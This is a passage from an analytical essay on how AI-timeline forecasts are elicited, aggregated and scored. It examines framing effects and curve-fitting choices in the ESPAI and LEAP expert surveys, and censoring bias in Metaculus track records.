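For AI, this bias would lead people who extend a trend by feel to forecast dates that are too late for any threshold. The LEAP forecasts for METR's 80% time horizon may be an example. The horizon was 1.5 hours in April 2026, and doubling every four months would take it to about 6 hours by the end of the year. Someone who assumed it would instead gain 0.75 hours every four months, as it had in the previous four, would forecast 3 hours. The public's median forecast was 3 hours, and the experts' was 3.4. But these medians also fit the older pace of doubling every seven months, so they don't show whether people were thinking in straight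 lines or expected the faster pace to end.

Experts who count doublings avoid the mistake of projecting exponential growth as a straight line, but they can still misjudge how quickly the doublings occur. Cotra's forecast for 2026 assumed steady doubling and still proved too low within weeks. The bias should matter most for untrained forecasters and distant thresholds, because each further doubling widens the gap between the exponential curve and a straight-line projection.

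Underestimating growth would also delay the dates from both ESPAI framings, so it could make both medians too late without causing any of the gap between them.

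## Survey experiments with AI researchers

Unlike the laboratory studies, ESPAI tests how wording affects AI researchers' answers. Its organisers give randomly chosen groups different versions of a question, so any large difference between the groups' answers must come from the version they saw.

### How ESPAI assigns its questions

For every question about timing, AI Impacts splits the respondents evenly at random. Half of them see fixed years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years from the date of the survey, and give a probability for each. The other half see fixed probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90%, and give the number of years until the chance reaches each level. Each person keeps the same framing throughout the survey, which reduces confusion. The fixed-years question about HLMI uses 40 years instead of 50. Grace and colleagues explain that an earlier round used 40 by mistake, and the team kept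 it so results would stay comparable.

Respondents are separately randomized to forecast either HLMI or full automation of labor (FAOL). In 2023 the team analysed 1,714 answers about HLMI and 774 about FAOL. For the HLMI question, 875 respondents were given fixed probabilities and 837 were given fixed years.

At least 90% of those who saw any given question answered it, which limits how much skipped questions could have made the two halves differ.

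### The gap between the framings

In 2023, HLMI was forecast to be 34 years away with fixed years and 17 with fixed probabilities. The team got both figures by fitting curves to each half's answers. The gap was about 20 years in all three published rounds, according to *high level machine intelligence and full automation of labor*, a post by a former AI Impacts employee. The combined forecast fell from 45 years in 2016 to 37 in 2022 and 24 in 2023, so the gap grew from a little under half of that forecast to about 70% of it.

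The 17-year gap is large compared with the other differences in the survey. The combined date moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT. Respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years sooner than the rest. Citation counts and time in the field had no significant effect.

Comparisons between years are more reliable when the framing stays the same. Among respondents given fixed probabilities, the date for a 50% chance of HLMI was about 12 years earlier in 2023 than in 2022, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 8 to 17 years. This supports the view that researchers' expectations had shifted, whichever framing produces more accurate forecasts.

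The gap also appears for ordinary jobs. AI Impacts published the raw 2023 answers about when machines could do a retail salesperson's job better and more cheaply than people. When asked how likely this was by given years, the median respondent gave a 50% chance by 2043, but when asked for the year it would reach given probabilities, about 85% of respondents put the 50% date in 2043 or earlier.

Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, who surveyed AI practitioners in 2018, objected that reports of such framing effects lacked statistical tests. The 2025 paper on ESPAI tests whether its forecasts changed significantly between 2022 and 2023, but not whether they differed significantly between framings.

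The published figures allow a rough check of whether the difference between the two halves is due to chance. The fixed-years half gave HLMI an average chance of 34.7% within 20 years. The curve for the other half had passed 50% by year 17, so the two differ by at least 15 percentage points at year 20. Probabilities lie between 0% and 100%, so their standard deviation cannot exceed 50 points, and with groups of this size the standard error of the difference is at most 2.4 points. The gap is more than six times that, so it is not due to chance.

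The objection was stronger when it was made. The 2016 survey had 259 responses about HLMI, or about 130 for each framing, and the same calculation gives a standard error of up to 6 points. The objection still matters for the 39 narrower tasks in the 2023 survey, which each received around 250 estimates, so a difference between framings on a single task could easily be noise.

Some of the gap may come from people who misread the fixed-years question. According to the published paper, in 2023 the team discarded 555 answers, from 206 people, that gave lower probabilities for later years. It also discarded 117 answers that added up to 100%, from people who had given falling probabilities elsewhere. Those respondents had probably divided 100% among separate periods instead of giving running totals.

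The team could not detect every case of this. Someone who thinks the chance is 10% in the first decade, 30% in the second and 60% later might type 10, 30 and 60, which looks valid, but the correct running totals are 10, 40 and 100. Such mistakes would make the fixed-years dates too late. The 206 people were about 7% of those who answered timing questions, or 15% of the fixed-years half if they were all in it, so misreading probably explains only part of the gap.

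### Different hazard rates from the same beliefs

In the raw answers, the framings also produce curves of different shapes. The table shows the hazard rates implied by the median answer to each HLMI question in 2023, using medians from the AI Impacts analysis and the method applied earlier to Ord's forecast.

| Framing | Median answer | Accumulated hazard | Average hazard since the previous answer |
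|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed years | 10% within 10 years | 0.105 | 1.1% a year |
| Fixed years | 30% within 20 years | 0.357 | 2.5% a year |
| Fixed years | 50% within 40 years | 0.693 | 1.7% a year |
| Fixed probabilities | 10% within 5 years | 0.105 | 2.1% a year |
| Fixed probabilities | 50% within 20 years | 0.693 | 3.9% a year |
| Fixed probabilities | 90% within 50 years | 2.303 | 5.4% a year |

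When the question fixes the probabilities, the hazard rises throughout, and a Weibull curve with a shape of about 1.3 fits all three answers well. When it fixes the years, the hazard rises and then falls, so no single Weibull curve fits.

Assuming a constant hazard between the answers, the fixed-probabilities curve implies a 26% chance of HLMI within 10 years and 83% within 40, while the fixed-years respondents gave 10% and 50%. The two curves differ most in what they imply after a long wait. If HLMI has not arrived by 2043, the fixed-years medians imply a 29% chance that it arrives in the next 20 years, and the fixed-probabilities medians imply 66%.

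These shapes need careful interpretation, because each median comes from a separate question and may be a different person's answer. The invented respondents below produce exactly the medians of the fixed-years half.

| Respondent | Within 10 years | Within 20 years | Within 40 years | Hazard in each period (a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 30% | 90% | 0%, 3.6%, 9.7% |
| B | 10% | 20% | 50% | 1.1%, 1.2%, 2.4% |
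| C | 25% | 40% | 45% | 2.9%, 2.2%, 0.4% |
| Median | 10% | 30% | 50% | 1.1%, 2.5%, 1.7% |

A and B think the hazard rises, and C thinks it falls. Nobody thinks it rises and then falls, although the medians do.

Real respondents disagreed at least as much as these three. In the half of the sample asked about fixed numbers of years, 15% put the chance of HLMI within 20 years at 4% or less, and another 15% put it at 75% or more.

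Rounding could also change the shape of both curves. If the median for year 20 had been 25% instead of 30%, the fixed-years hazard would have risen slightly throughout, from 1.1% to 1.8% and then 2.0% a year. If the median year for a 90% chance had been 75 instead of 50, then after year 20 the fixed-probabilities hazard would have fallen to 2.9% a year, still higher than the fixed-years hazard for the same period. The higher hazard under fixed probabilities is therefore better supported than the exact shape of either curve.

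The fixed-probabilities question may itself help make its curve steep, because it asks everyone to name a year by which HLMI is 90% likely, and few people typed "never". The analysts recorded "never" as 100 million years, so each such answer adds about 114,000 years to the average of 875 answers. The average for the 90% question was 457,000 years, which corresponds to about four people answering "never". With fixed years, doubters can give a low probability for the last date, and 15% of respondents gave 10% or less for year 40.

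### Every task and every job

ESPAI's other large gap is between forecasts for HLMI, which covers every task, and FAOL, which covers every occupation. The table gives the combined forecasts from both framings.

| Survey | 10% chance of HLMI | 10% chance of FAOL | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2036 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2050 | 2060 | 2164 |
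| 2023 | 2027 | 2037 | 2047 | 2116 |

(The text of the 2025 paper gives 2136 for the 2016 FAOL forecast, and its table gives 2138.)

In the 2023 survey, the forecast date for a 50% chance of full automation of labor (FAOL) was 69 years later than the date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). At the 10% level, the gap was only ten years. The FAOL dates also vary more between surveys, partly because the samples were small (97 responses in 2016 and 202 in 2022).

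The gap also appears in the raw answers. When respondents were given a 50% probability and asked for the number of years, the median answer was 20 years for HLMI and 70 years for FAOL. When they were given 20 years and asked for the probability, the median answer was 30% for HLMI and 2% for FAOL.

For FAOL, the two framings overlap at only one probability, 10%. Respondents given fixed probabilities put a 10% chance 40 years away, while those given fixed years gave 10% for year 50, the last year they were asked about. The fixed-years answers therefore contain almost no information about when FAOL becomes more likely than not, and the date of 2116 depends partly on how analysts extend the curves.

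The order of the dates is surprising, as is the gap between them. If an occupation is a bundle of tasks, machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers can also do every occupation, so FAOL could not come later than HLMI. The former AI Impacts employee reports that Katja Grace, who leads ESPAI, originally meant "task" to be broad enough to include whole occupations. Under that reading, the HLMI dates should be similar to the FAOL dates or somewhat later.

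### Possible explanations for the HLMI and FAOL gap

The two questions differ in several ways, so random assignment shows that the differences together affect forecasts, but not which of them are responsible. Grace and colleagues listed several possible causes in their preprint, and the former employee worked through what each would imply.

Respondents may think of a task as narrow and well specified, and of a job as including vaguer responsibilities. Machines could then do every "task" long before they could do every job. The forecasts for AI research fit this idea. The 2023 respondents gave AI a 50% chance of being able to run a machine-learning study and write a publishable paper within 19 years. They expected the job of AI researcher to become automatable later than any of the 39 tasks, including solving a famous open problem in mathematics, for which the figure was 27 years. If this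 explanation is right, saying in the HLMI question that a whole job counts as a task should shrink the gap between the task and job forecasts.

A related possibility is that respondents include physical work when they think about jobs but not when they think about tasks. The gap would then mean that they expect robots to need more than 50 years to catch up after AI has mastered mental work. This is hard to believe, because they also gave even odds that AI could wire a new house within 17 years and expected it to fold laundry sooner.

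Respondents also named occupations they expected to be among the last to become automatable. The most common category was computer and mathematical work, with 91 answers, followed by science with 77, healthcare with 56 and management with 49. Healthcare includes some manual skill, but the list does not suggest that most respondents were thinking of manual work.

Earlier questions may also have affected the forecasts. Before forecasting FAOL, respondents forecast the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named an occupation likely to be among the last to be automated, which directs attention to the hardest cases. People who forecast HLMI had instead seen four of the 39 tasks, most of which respondents expected AI to do within ten years, and may have taken those four as typical of "every task".

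Existing data could test this explanation, because the survey chose each person's four tasks at random. The former employee suggests checking whether people who saw harder tasks gave later dates for HLMI. A new survey could also ask half of the HLMI group, before they give a date, to name the last task that machines will master. If the preceding questions cause much of the gap, that half should give later dates than the other half.

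Another difference is that only the HLMI question tells respondents to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption". People who expect a disaster would therefore give later dates for FAOL. With fixed years, the median chance within 20 years is 30% for HLMI and 2% for FAOL. If disruption alone caused that difference, respondents would have to expect it to prevent 14 out of every 15 cases in which HLMI would otherwise arrive by then. The former employee doubts that respondents expected that much disruption, and suspects that most did not read the wording closely enough for the clause to matter. AI Impacts could easily test the clause's effect by removing it for a random half of the HLMI group.

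Respondents may also have thought about adoption when they read "full automation of labor", although both questions say "Think feasibility, not adoption". If so, their forecasts imply that people will keep some jobs for half a century or more after machines could do every job better and more cheaply. That could happen, for instance if laws require human workers, but FAOL would then be a forecast about institutions as well as technology. Researchers could test this explanation by asking people separately when a job could be automated and when it will be.

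A commenter on the post suggested a different motive. Automating every occupation includes automating chief executives and political leaders, so some respondents may give a late date to avoid the conclusion that people would lose control. Management did come up among the last occupations to be automated, which fits this explanation, but computer work and science came up more often.

The most plausible explanations for the gap seem to be that respondents read "task" narrowly and that earlier questions influenced their answers. The two could reinforce each other, since people unsure what "every task" covers would naturally look to the examples they had just seen. The former employee's best guess also involves what respondents imagine a task to be. But the evidence for both explanations is indirect, and the gap could have several causes.

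ESPAI also contains a third estimate, which does not depend on whether the question asks about tasks or occupations. Respondents said how long they had worked in their area of AI and how much of the distance to human-level performance it had covered in that time. Grace and colleagues projected each answer forward at a constant rate of progress. The median projection reached human-level performance in 19 years, compared with 24 years for HLMI and 93 for FAOL.

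This is weak support for the HLMI date. Most respondents said that progress had sped up during their careers, while a straight line assumes a constant pace, so 19 years may be too long for the typical area. But AI as a whole might need the slowest area to catch up, and the median doesn't show how long that would take.

### Wording changes that mattered less

Some of ESPAI's wording experiments found little or no effect. In 2023 the team asked respondents how much society should prioritise AI safety research, and showed half of them an added example about bias in AI models. The two groups' answers did not differ significantly.

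One group of researchers estimated the chance that AI advances would ever cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Another group estimated the chance of this happening within the next 100 years. The median was 5% in both groups. The average was 16.2% with no time limit and 14.4% with the 100-year limit, a difference of less than twice the standard error, so chance could explain it. Respondents may have ignored the deadline, or they may have thought that nearly all of the risk falls within the next 100 years.

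A third version of the question was about the same outcome caused specifically by humans failing to control AI. This is a special case of extinction from AI advances, so it cannot be more likely, yet the estimates were higher, with a median of 10% and an average of 19.4%. The same reversal appeared in AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), which suggested that it might be noise. The 2023 groups were several times larger, and their averages differed by about 2.7 standard errors, so noise is an unlikely explanation. Naming a cause seems to have raised the estimates, as a more detailed description did in the laboratory studies.

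### A 2019 survey with different wording

Baobao Zhang and colleagues ran a related survey in 2019, between the first two ESPAI rounds, and reported it in *Forecasting AI Progress*. They invited 2,652 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2018, and 524 took part. The team used 1, 5 and 10 years for the fixed-years questions and asked when milestones would be "achieved and made public".

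ESPAI's task questions instead ask when a milestone will be feasible, meaning that a leading laboratory could build it within a year if it chose to. A researcher answering both surveys with the same beliefs should give later dates in Zhang's, because someone has to build the system and announce it. For a task that nobody has much reason to automate, the delay could be long.

The shorter horizons may have the opposite effect, because respondents drawn towards the middle year on the questionnaire would give earlier dates. Similar results from the two surveys would therefore not show that wording is unimportant.

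Zhang and colleagues found that HLMI forecasts did not differ significantly from those in the 2016 survey, for which they put the 50% date at 2058, and concluded that forecasts had been stable. But they had also changed the definition of HLMI, and AI Impacts warns that much of their data is therefore not directly comparable with its own. The new wording could have hidden a change in opinion.

Among people who took both surveys, the combined date for a 50% chance of HLMI moved from 2062 to 2076. Differences between samples cannot explain this shift. These respondents may have become more sceptical in three years, or the new wording may have produced later dates, and the design cannot separate the two explanations. The ESPAI team had a better opportunity to separate them in 2022, when it contacted everyone who had completed either earlier survey and gave them the questions they had answered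 before.

### The next round

The 2023 survey's figures appear to be the latest published, though Katja Grace wrote in AI Impacts' FAQ in October 2025 that the 2024 results were "coming soon". The 2023 figures show what researchers thought in October of that year, before most of the progress that now shapes forecasts.

The new round may show whether the framing gap has shrunk as HLMI has come to seem closer. If the combined date keeps approaching, the gap cannot stay near 20 years for long, because the fixed-probabilities date cannot be earlier than the present. Explaining the difference between HLMI and FAOL would probably take new questions. The former employee suggests asking some people about both milestones, which would show whether individual respondents believe that machines will be able to do every task decades before they can do every job.

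## How survey answers become a headline year

The headline date from the 2023 ESPAI, a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047, combines many respondents' answers. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three pairs, averaged the curves, and took the year in which the average reached 50%. The fitting and the averaging both add assumptions about the hazard rate that respondents never saw. A later analyst who made different choices with the same data got 2073.

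### One respondent's three points

Suppose a respondent gives HLMI a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50, which were the median answers under fixed probabilities. Since the 2016 survey, Grace and colleagues have fitted a gamma distribution to such answers. In the gamma-mixture formula, this distribution described a forecaster's doubt about the hazard rate. Here it describes the waiting time itself, with a probability density proportional to

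t^(k − 1) × exp(−t/θ)

where k is the shape and θ the scale. When k is a whole number, this is the waiting time for k steps that must happen one after another, each with a constant hazard of 1/θ. If k is above 1, the hazard starts at zero because all the steps still lie ahead. It then rises towards 1/θ but never passes it, because after a long wait probably only the last step remains. With k = 1 the hazard is constant, and with k below 1 it falls.

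A gamma distribution with a shape of 1.5 and a scale of 16.9 years fits this respondent's answers well, giving probabilities of 10%, 50% and 88% at the three dates. Its hazard is 3.0% a year at year five, 4.4% at year 20 and 5.2% at year 50, and can never exceed 5.9%. A Weibull curve with a shape of 1.3 fits equally well, but its hazard reaches 5.9% at year 50 and 7.3% at year 100, and keeps rising. The answers don't show which curve is right, so the limit on the hazard comes from the analyst's choice of the gamma distribution.

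The choice of curve hardly matters for this respondent, since both curves leave less than a 1% chance that HLMI takes more than a century. It matters more when the curve has to extend far beyond the answers. For someone who gives the fixed-years medians for FAOL (0% within 10 years, 2% within 20 and 10% within 50), a gamma curve puts the 50% date 158 years away and a Weibull curve puts it 142 years away. If the hazard rate after year 50 instead stays at its average from years 20 to 50, the 50% date is 257 years away.

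### When the curve misses an answer

A gamma curve has two adjustable numbers, so it can match any two of a respondent's points exactly but usually not all three. In a 2024 reanalysis of the 2023 data for AI Impacts, Tom Adamczewski found that the typical fit was acceptable but more than 15% were extremely poor. In the worst cases the curve went through two points and missed the third, which was always the 10% or the 90% point. One respondent gave a milestone a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave it 99.98%.

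The fitted curve tends to miss an outer answer before the middle one because the analysts chose the curve with the smallest sum of squared differences between its probabilities and the respondent's. A curve that overshoots a 90% answer is off by at most 10 percentage points, which adds at most 0.01 to the sum, while missing the 50% answer by 25 points adds 0.0625.

A fitted gamma curve can imply the opposite of what a respondent believes. Suppose someone gives a 10% chance within 10 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 100. These answers imply a hazard of 5.9% a year between years 10 and 20 and 2.0% a year after that, so this person thinks that if the milestone doesn't come fairly soon, it may take a long time. The least-squares gamma curve passes through the first two points but gives almost exactly 100% at year 100. Its hazard is 8% a year at year 20 and climbs towards 21%.

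Adamczewski prefers the log loss, which for a respondent's probability p and a curve's probability q is

−[p × ln(q) + (1 − p) × ln(1 − q)]

Log loss heavily penalises a curve for treating an uncertain outcome as certain. In the example, ignoring the 90% answer raises the loss by 0.93, while missing the 50% answer by 25 points raises it by 0.14. Fits that used log loss avoided the extreme errors.

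Squared error may also explain why the number substituted for "never" makes no difference. Grace and colleagues used 100 million years in 2023 and report that their results were insensitive to that choice. (In 2022 they had used the largest number of years any other respondent gave.) If a respondent gives ordinary years for 10% and 50% but "never" for 90%, the best least-squares curve ignores the "never" and implies that HLMI is certain to come eventually, even though the respondent doubts it.

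Adamczewski also replaced the gamma curves with "flexible" ones, which interpolate through all three points. Neither this change nor the log loss moved the combined curve much, and he writes that he doesn't fully understand why. Part of the reason is probably that averaging shrinks the errors in individual curves. If 15% of the curves are 10 points too high at some date, they raise the average of all the curves by only 1.5 points.

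### Averaging people who disagree

The second step, averaging the curves, affects the hazard much more. Grace and colleagues took the mean of all respondents' probabilities at each date. The result is a mixture of their distributions, so its hazard can fall even when every respondent's hazard rises.

Two researchers can both have gamma curves with a shape of 3, and so both expect the hazard to rise, even if the optimist's median is 10 years away and the pessimist's is 100.

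| Years from now | Optimist's hazard | Pessimist's hazard | Hazard of the averaged curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.4% a year | 0.02% a year | 3.4% a year |
| 10 | 13% a year | 0.1% a year | 4.5% a year |
| 20 | 19% a year | 0.2% a year | 1.9% a year |
| 40 | 22% a year | 0.6% a year | 0.6% a year |
| 100 | 25% a year | 1.3% a year | 1.3% a year |

The averaged curve's hazard falls from year 10 to year 40, although neither researcher expects a fall. After 20 years without the milestone, the optimist was probably wrong, so the pessimist's low hazard counts for more. An outsider who thinks one of the two is right, but can't tell which, should adopt the averaged curve. Its falling hazard reflects how the outsider's view of the two researchers would change during the wait, not a belief among the experts that progress will get harder.

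The width of the averaged curve also combines each person's own uncertainty with the disagreement among them. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that each accounts for roughly half of the total variation in the LEAP experts' forecasts across all questions. Reading the whole width as the typical expert's uncertainty therefore makes experts seem less sure than they are.

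Graphs of the ESPAI results may also have led readers to overestimate how much researchers agree. They show a 95% confidence interval around the average, which is narrow because the sample is large. The interval measures how precisely the survey estimated the average, and Grace and colleagues warn that its narrowing since 2022 doesn't mean that researchers have converged. Adamczewski replaced it with a band that contains the middle half of respondents' curves. In that band, the chance of full automation by 2048 ranges from 1% to 60%.

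### Mean or median, and one question or two

Analysts can also combine curves by taking the mean or median year. The mean tends to be skewed late because an answer can be thousands of years too late but only a few years too early. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom's survey of 2012–13 let respondents pick any year up to 5000, and *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that the median date for a 50% chance of HLMI was 2040 and the mean was 2081. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), which used ESPAI's gamma fit for five scenarios of social change, printed the medians and means beside the fitted aggregate so readers could compare them.

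Averaging probabilities has the opposite weakness, because it nearly ignores very small ones. The mean of 10% and 1% is 5.5%, and the mean of 10% and 0.1% is 5.05%, although 0.1% is a far stronger opinion than 1%. Some statisticians recommend the geometric mean of the odds, which gives 3.2% and 1.0%. Adamczewski could not use it, because in nearly every year many respondents' curves are so close to 0% or 100% that a single one decides the result. When he first raised probabilities below 10% to 10% and lowered those above 90% to 90%, the geometric mean roughly matched the ordinary mean. So taking the ordinary mean amounts to distrusting any answer below 10% or above 90%, which is odd for a survey that asks directly for the 10% and 90% dates.

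Adamczewski used the median of the respondents' probabilities at each date, which is practical because taking the median of the years at each probability gives the same curve. In every case he plotted, the median curve starts below the mean curve and later overtakes it, so the forecast looks more confident. The effect is strongest for FAOL, where answers for 2080 and 2100 cluster near 0% and near 100%. If 55% of researchers answered 0% and 45% answered 100%, the mean would be 45% and the median 0%, but a small shift in opinion would move the median to 100%.

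He also pooled the HLMI and FAOL answers with equal weight. He argues that they are two framings of one question, and that readers will remember a single headline whatever the analysts do. Of 20 articles citing the 2023 survey, six reported only the HLMI date, one reported both dates and 13 reported neither.

The table shows the dates, with the hazards calculated from them.

| Analysis of the 2023 answers | 20% by | 50% by | 80% by | Average hazard up to each date (a year) |
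|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI only, gamma curves, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 | 2.8%, 2.9%, 1.5% |
| FAOL only, gamma curves, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 | 0.8%, 0.8%, 0.1% |
| Both pooled, flexible curves, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 | 0.9%, 1.9%, 3.1% |

(The published date for FAOL is 2116, slightly later than the 2110 in Adamczewski's version of the same method.)

The move from 2047 to 2073 comes almost entirely from pooling. Keeping the mean and averaging the first two rows' curves gives a curve that reaches 50% in about 2074, assuming a constant hazard between the listed dates. The choice between mean and median changes the rest of the curve. The simple average reaches 20% in about 2036 and only 65% by 2110, while the median curve reaches 20% in 2048 and 80% in 2103. The hazard also falls in the later years of both mean curves but rises throughout the median one.

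The pooled median curve takes 55 years to go from 20% to 80%, compared with 79 years for HLMI alone and almost 800 for FAOL alone. Combining two groups whose medians differ by 60 years should not produce a forecast more certain than either group's. This is a good reason to treat the median curve as a description of the middle respondent, not as a measure of uncertainty about the date. Adamczewski is similarly cautious in his own ratings.

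| Change from the original analysis | Effect | His confidence that it is an improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Show the middle half of responses | High, for readers' understanding | Very high |
| Pool HLMI and FAOL | High, for readers' understanding | Moderate |
| Use the median instead of the mean | High, for the numbers | Very low |
| Use curves that pass through all three points | Minimal | High |

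So he is most confident about a change to the presentation, and only moderately confident about the change that moved the headline date by 26 years. Pooling is right if respondents took HLMI and FAOL to mean the same event. If they read "every task" more narrowly than "every occupation", as seems likely, 2073 doesn't estimate the date of either event. Adamczewski replies that the original analysis already averages the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers, but those respondents all read the same definition of the milestone.

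AI Impacts announced in *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* that the code is public, and it plans to use the code for later rounds. If the next headline year is calculated differently from the last, readers will need the old calculation repeated on the new answers to tell a change of opinion from a change of method.

### Asking whether before asking when

The spring 2026 LEAP survey avoided the problem of "never" answers by first asking whether most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and then in what year. The Forecasting Research Institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, beats the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

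The table repeats the yearly hazards implied by the median expert's answers, which were an 80% chance of AGI before 2100 and quartile dates of 2039, 2050 and 2065. It also adds a column that leaves out the first step and treats AGI before 2100 as certain.

| Period | Overall chance by the end | Average hazard | Average hazard without the first step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2026 to 2039 | 20% | 1.6% a year | 2.1% a year |
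| 2040 to 2050 | 40% | 2.6% a year | 3.7% a year |
| 2051 to 2065 | 60% | 2.7% a year | 4.6% a year |
| 2066 to 2099 | 80% | 2.0% a year | No upper limit |

(The first figure was 1.7% in the earlier table, which counted only 13 years to 2039.)

The first step therefore changes the shape of the hazard as well as its level. With this step, the hazard levels off around mid-century and then falls, instead of rising until AGI becomes certain in 2099, which few experts can believe. The fall depends heavily on one answer, because the last two hazards would both have been about 3.5% if the median expert had said 90% instead of 80%.

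Asking in two steps lets sceptics state their doubt directly. Müller and Bostrom's respondents were asked about particular probabilities and could tick "never" for each, so someone who gave a milestone a 30% chance of never happening would tick it only at the 90% level. In the LEAP design, the same person first answers 70% and then gives dates.

The design can also introduce errors when a respondent ignores the word "if" and gives the same dates as for a plain date question. An expert whose overall chance reaches 50% in 2057 would then enter 2057 as the median, and the analyst would multiply by 0.8 and record a 40% chance by that year. This would count the expert's doubt twice and push the forecast later. Leaving out the first step, as in the Institute's headline of 2050, pushes the forecast earlier.

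Multiplying the panel's medians can also misstate the median of the experts' overall chances. Suppose three experts put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 100%, 80% and 30%, and the chance that it comes by 2050, if it comes before 2100, at 30%, 70% and 50%. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But multiplying each expert's own two answers gives 30%, 56% and 15%, with a median of 30%. The Institute could avoid this by multiplying each person's answers first and publishing the median of the results.

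The question also depends on the panel's future opinion, a complication that titotal raised about an earlier LEAP question in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. If everyone expects 60% of the panel to call the systems of 2045 AGI, then everyone, including the 40% who would not, should be nearly certain that the question will resolve by then. Disagreement about what counts as AGI can disappear from the probabilities, which makes the curve look steeper than the experts' views about the technology warrant.

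The Institute's post also gives two definitions of the milestone. The main text uses the 90th-percentile professional as the standard, but a footnote describes the question as being about when a commercial system first outperforms "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. The footnote's standard is harder to meet, so a reader who relies on it will take the 2050 date as a forecast of more capable AI than the main text describes.

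## What the records of past forecasts show

HLMI has not arrived, so nobody can score the forecasts behind the 2047 and 2073 headlines. But forecasters have also answered hundreds of questions about smaller AI developments, many of which have now resolved. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* lists the shortage of resolved forecasts among the field's weaknesses. Those that exist are easy to misread because the questions that resolve first are not a fair sample of all the questions asked.

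### Two scores and the Metaculus record

The Brier score of a yes-or-no forecast is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where yes counts as 1 and no as 0, so lower scores are better. A forecaster who says 40% scores 0.36 if the event happens and 0.16 if it doesn't. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25, and someone who picks probabilities at random averages 0.33.

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) extends the Brier score to a whole probability curve. For a date question, each date in the question's range is a possible deadline, and the forecaster's probability that the event happens by that date gets a Brier score. In the version Metaculus uses, the CRPS is the average of these scores.

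In 2023 Metaculus scored its forecasts on resolved AI questions with both measures, in response to a claim that its forecasters did little better than chance on AI.

| | 64 yes-or-no questions (Brier) | 88 continuous questions (CRPS) |
|---|---|---|
| Community Prediction (median of users) | 0.207 | 0.096 |
| Metaculus Prediction (gives more weight to users with good records) | 0.182 | 0.103 |
| Baseline without information | 0.25 | 0.172 |

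The baseline gives 50% to every yes-or-no question and treats every value in a continuous question's range as equally likely. Both predictions beat it, and Metaculus concluded that its forecasters did better on continuous questions. But the two columns are based on different questions, and the continuous ones cover quantities as well as dates, so the comparison doesn't show that people forecast better when asked for a date than when given a deadline.

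Over many questions whose outcomes fall evenly across the range, a forecaster who knows nothing averages 0.167 on the CRPS and 0.25 on the Brier score. The CRPS average is lower because many deadlines inside a range are easy. Almost everyone can tell that a milestone probably won't arrive in the first month and probably will by the last.

Dividing each score by its baseline doesn't solve the problem, because the question writer chooses the range. Suppose a forecaster thinks a milestone will arrive within ten years, with every date equally likely, and it arrives after five. If the question's range is ten years, the forecast and the baseline both have a CRPS of 0.083. If the range is a century, the same forecast scores 0.008 and the baseline scores 0.29. The forecast now looks 34 times as good as the baseline only because the range is wider. A fair test would ask randomly chosen groups about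 the same milestones in both forms and compare the Brier scores at the same dates.

The sample of yes-or-no questions is also small. Even a forecaster who correctly gives each event a 30% chance has an expected Brier score of 0.21. When Metaculus simulated outcomes assuming the community's probabilities were exactly right, the score was worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time.

### Why the earliest results are all yes

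Suppose a platform opens 100 questions about different milestones, each with a ten-year deadline. Forecasters correctly give each milestone a 40% chance of arriving by its deadline. If the hazard rate is constant, about 14 milestones arrive within three years, and their questions resolve yes. No question can resolve no by then, because the other milestones still have seven years to arrive.

After three years, every question resolved so far on the platform has come out yes, the average Brier score is 0.36, and the forecasters seem to have badly underestimated AI progress. When the last deadline passes, 40 questions have resolved yes and 60 no, the average score is 0.24, and the apparent bias has disappeared.

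Open questions are censored, meaning that observation stopped before anyone could learn when the event happens. Waiting doesn't get rid of censoring if the platform keeps adding questions. Suppose it opened 100 questions ten years ago, 100 six years ago and 100 three years ago. In the oldest group, 40 have resolved yes and 60 no. In the other two groups, 26 and 14 have resolved yes and the rest are open. Counting only resolved questions gives 80 yes out of 140, or 57%. Counting open questions as failures gives 80 out of 300, or 27%. The correct figure is 40%, the share in the oldest group, where every question has resolved.

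The Kaplan–Meier estimate, which Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published in 1958, recovers the correct figure by using each question for as long as it has been observed. The method divides the time since opening into periods. For each period, it takes the questions that were still open at the start and are old enough to cover the whole period, and finds the share whose milestone did not arrive. Multiplying these shares gives the survival probability.

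| Years since opening | Questions observed | Milestones that arrived | Share that did not arrive | Survival probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | 300 | 42 | 86% | 86% |
| 3 to 6 | 172 | 24 | 86% | 74% |
| 6 to 10 | 74 | 14 | 81% | 60% |

The youngest questions contribute to the first row and then leave the calculation, so they no longer count as either successes or failures. The 60% in the last row agrees with the true 40% chance of arrival. (The standard version updates at every arrival instead of once per period. It gives the same answer here.)

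The method assumes that questions which leave observation have the same hazard as those that stay, which can be false on a forecasting platform. If AI progress has sped up, recent questions may have a higher hazard than old ones, but only the old ones have been open long enough to provide evidence about later years. Administrators may also leave questions unresolved after their deadlines. One person who wrote many of Metaculus's AI questions planned to resolve up to 40 overdue ones in 2021, but had not done so 18 months later. If most of those should have resolved no, yes outcomes are overrepresented among the resolved questions.

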